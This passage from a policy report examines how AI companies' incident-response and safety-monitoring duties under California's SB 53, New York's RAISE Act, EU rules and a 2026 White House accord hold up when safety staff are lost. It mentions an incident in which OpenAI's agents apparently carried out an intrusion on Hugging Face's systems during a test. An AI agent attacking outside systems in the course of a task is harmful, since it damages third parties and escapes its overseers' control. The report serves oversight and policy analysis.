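All of these deadlines depend on when somebody at the company learns of a problem. Suppose a classifier flags a critical incident on 1 March. If a reviewer reads the flag that day, the report to California is due by 16 March. If the flag waits nine days in a backlog, as in the earlier example of a team that lost 30% of its reviewers, the company can argue that it discovered the incident on 10 March and has until 25 March. Cutting reviewers would then have given it extra time to report. California could reply that the company discovered the incident when the classifier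 flagged it, but SB 53 doesn't define "discovering".

Under New York's second trigger, a company can't postpone the deadline by putting off a formal decision if its staff already know enough to believe an incident has occurred. But each employee may know only some of the facts, as at OpenAI in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. A court might then have to decide whether the company "learned" something that no single employee knew.

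Neither state law sets a minimum number of responders or requires a plan for losing them. New York comes closest by making large developers name a first, second and third contact for questions from the government. A developer must file this information again if the model's ownership changes or the details change materially, and it can owe $1,000 for each day it fails to file. Laying off all three contacts would therefore at least require a new filing. But the contacts' job is to answer officials, and nothing requires them to know how to suspend an account. The EU code goes a little further because its signatories promise to give the people who manage serious risks enough staff, money and computing power, though it doesn't specify how much is enough.

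A sale could also leave a gap, because both states define a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. If a buyer acquires the whole company, that company remains the developer, but a buyer that takes only the model from an insolvent company and never trains it further might not count as one. Even if it did count, a small buyer might not be fined for failing to report, since those fines apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates.

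SB 53 also imposes duties that apply when there is no incident. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. They also must not make materially misleading statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A company whose monitoring team had walked out would therefore take a legal risk by telling customers that its monitoring was unaffected, at least if its framework promised that monitoring.

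*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California will need to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Several contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in this reporting, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports.

### What the companies' own frameworks promise

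SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework that covers how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to keep ten trained responders, the state could fine it for keeping fewer, even though no law requires ten.

This also gives companies a reason to promise little. They can change a promise quickly because the law gives them 30 days to publish a material change and the justification for it. A company could cut its minimum from ten responders to four on the day of a layoff and wait a month to disclose and justify the cut.

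The four main developers' 2025 frameworks had no such number to cut. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives the final decision on severe risks to the chief executive or a designee, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee. That works in ordinary times, but during OpenAI's leadership fight in November 2023 it would have made the most serious safety decisions depend on the post that was in dispute.

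OpenAI described its response arrangements in more detail in a Future of Life Institute survey, saying it has protocols specifically for AI safety incidents and thresholds for escalating them. California probably couldn't fine OpenAI for abandoning these unless they also appear in the company's framework.

Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, included a Responsible Scaling Officer and promised exercises to prepare for events such as theft of model weights or a severe jailbreak. If the officer were among those who left, the exercises would be more useful than the job title, provided that somebody ran them without the officer.

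Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal governance bodies review responses to dangerous capabilities. The company also aims to inform governments if a model reaches a capability threshold and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. This commitment depends on what the model can do, so losing the staff who monitor the model would not trigger it.

xAI made the plainest promise to stop a model. Its August 2025 framework says that in an imminent catastrophe it would contact the police, cut off the users involved and, if necessary, shut the system down temporarily. It also says xAI intends to assign owners to particular risks. The promise is worth having, but xAI's tiny safety team could easily have failed to notice the event that was supposed to trigger it.

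### How banks plan for disruption

Financial regulators have gone further in making firms plan for the loss of people and systems. British banks must identify their important business services, such as letting customers make payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. An impact tolerance is the most disruption a service can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable, and it must include a time limit. Banks must also map the people, technology and suppliers behind each service. Since March 2025, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have expected banks to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The FCA suggests testing the loss of key people as one such scenario.

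The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have continuity plans for their computer systems and generally to test those plans at least once a year. It also deals better with slow discovery. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, so it can't gain time by leaving the incident unclassified. However, neither deadline starts until the firm notices the incident.

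Under both systems, the test is whether the service can survive a disruption, and the firm works out how many responders that takes. This is probably better than a fixed headcount for AI as well, because ten reviewers may be plenty for one service and far too few for another. However, a headcount rule is easier to check, and a company could break it only by actually losing people, whereas a company can meet a tolerance for disruption on paper by setting it too loosely.

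For safety monitoring, an equivalent rule would have to measure supervision as well as whether the model answers requests. The limits below are invented.

| Function | Longest tolerable disruption | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading urgent flags | One hour before someone reads a flag | Send harmless test cases at random times, including nights |
| Screening for severe harms | Five minutes, after which the service refuses the affected requests | Disable the classifier in a controlled test |
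| Suspending a dangerous account | 30 minutes after the decision | Have a substitute suspend a test account |
| Reporting an imminent threat | Two hours after a reviewer confirms it | Call the outside contact in an agreed drill |

The company would also have to name its scenarios. In one, it might lose half of its safety team in a single day. In another, the chief executive's authority might be in dispute while the main cloud supplier is slow to help. If the company missed a limit, it would have to add people or cut back the service.

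Even if staff answer 20 independent test cases within the hour, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, or about ten months at one a day. The company would have to start again after a large layoff, because the earlier results came from a different team.

Someone must also be accountable for the result. In Britain, a bank's board approves its tolerances, and a named senior manager is usually responsible for resilience. After Lloyds sold TSB to the Spanish bank Sabadell, TSB moved its customers from Lloyds' computer systems to new ones in April 2018. Many customers couldn't use their accounts properly, and the bank didn't return to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million and later fined its former chief information officer £81,620 personally. No AI safety manager faces a comparable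 penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which fine the company.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company promises four layers of safeguards: internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all of their reports.

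A company in turmoil may benefit most from the team that checks its controls. This team has to make sure that monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A team doing this properly should notice if a classifier has been off for eleven months or if urgent alerts reach only people who have left.

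The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They would also announce by then how they planned to put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum internal standards for those controls and would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

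Four weeks is very little time to build a team, so companies that meet the deadline will probably reassign people or rename existing teams. If those people come from the review queue or the on-call rota, the company could have more people checking its monitoring but fewer doing it. The published commitments don't set a team size or require the company to replace members who leave.

The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor in December and postpone the audit during a leadership fight in February without missing a deadline.

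### Who else could notice or step in

If a company can't supervise its own model, outsiders may see some of the resulting harm, but few can see enough to understand it and even fewer can stop the model.

| Outsider | What it can see | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Computing use and network traffic; prompts and replies too if it runs the model for customers | Often, by cutting off servers or access, but at great cost to ordinary users |
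| Rival laboratory | Abuse on its own service and information that other companies share | No, unless the company depends on it for a model |
| US government AI institute | Models that companies submit for testing | No |
| European Commission's AI Office | Incident reports, plus documents and model access that it can demand | The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
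| Outside auditor | Whatever its agreement with the company covers | No, but it can warn the board |
| Whistleblower | Internal alerts, messages and decisions | Only if their job gives them that power |
| Affected company | Activity on its own systems | No, but it can block the attack and call the police |

A cloud provider can stop a model fastest but often has the least information about why it should. If it only rents out servers, it may see a jump in traffic without knowing whether a popular new feature or an attack caused it. It may also have money at stake, as Microsoft did during OpenAI's leadership fight in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, are not among the accord's six signatories. An AI company could agree with its provider beforehand on a narrower emergency step, such as blocking a research network's outside connections when a named responder asks.

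Rival laboratories can help when abusers move between services. An investigator at one company may recognize an account pattern that a short-handed competitor has missed, but a warning helps only if someone at the competitor reads it. Companies could exchange the equivalent of New York's three contacts, preferably with at least one in a different department from the others.

Government institutes mainly test models before release. According to EY, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation made voluntary agreements with several developers in May 2026 for early access to their models. Such tests can show that a model is capable of a serious cyberattack, but not whether a company's alerts are going unread, because the institute doesn't see the company's live alert queue.

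The European Commission has more formal power. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model and, if a serious risk justifies it, require the provider to withdraw the model. But an order takes time to prepare, so it's better suited to a company that has gone without proper monitoring for weeks than to an attack already under way.

California and New York can fine a company, but neither state's law expressly lets officials switch off a model over a safety incident. In California, members of the public as well as developers can report incidents through a state portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Under SB 53, the state must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so a laid-off moderator's warning could go unreviewed.

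Auditors have deeper access than most outsiders, but the company usually sets the limits of that access, as OpenAI did for METR. An audit contract could require the company to tell the auditor within a day of losing, say, a quarter of its safety staff, and to let the auditor send a test case through the review queue that week. Requiring the board committee's approval to dismiss the auditor would also help, because otherwise a new chief executive could end the inquiry by cancelling the contract.

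Outsiders may learn that no one is covering a safety monitoring shift only if a current or former employee tells them. California's SB 53 protects these whistleblowers only in part. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), its special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Moderators employed by a contractor would probably not qualify. The law protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside researchers. The report must also concern a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and an unread queue of ordinary threats might not count as either. Other employees are still covered by California's general whistleblower law.

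A layoff can make retaliation harder to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway, and closing a whole department may give it a ready explanation. Someone who sees a layoff coming therefore has reason to put a warning in writing early, through the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide. The company must update that person every month on its investigation and share the warning with its directors at least once a quarter, so the night shift may already be gone by the time the directors see it.

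Affected companies have the most direct evidence and a strong motive to act on it. Hugging Face was responding to the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, but it could protect only its own systems. To stop the agents, it needed someone at OpenAI who could connect the evidence from both companies and shut down the test. Outside victims should therefore have an emergency number that reaches the incident commander on duty and still works after a reorganization.
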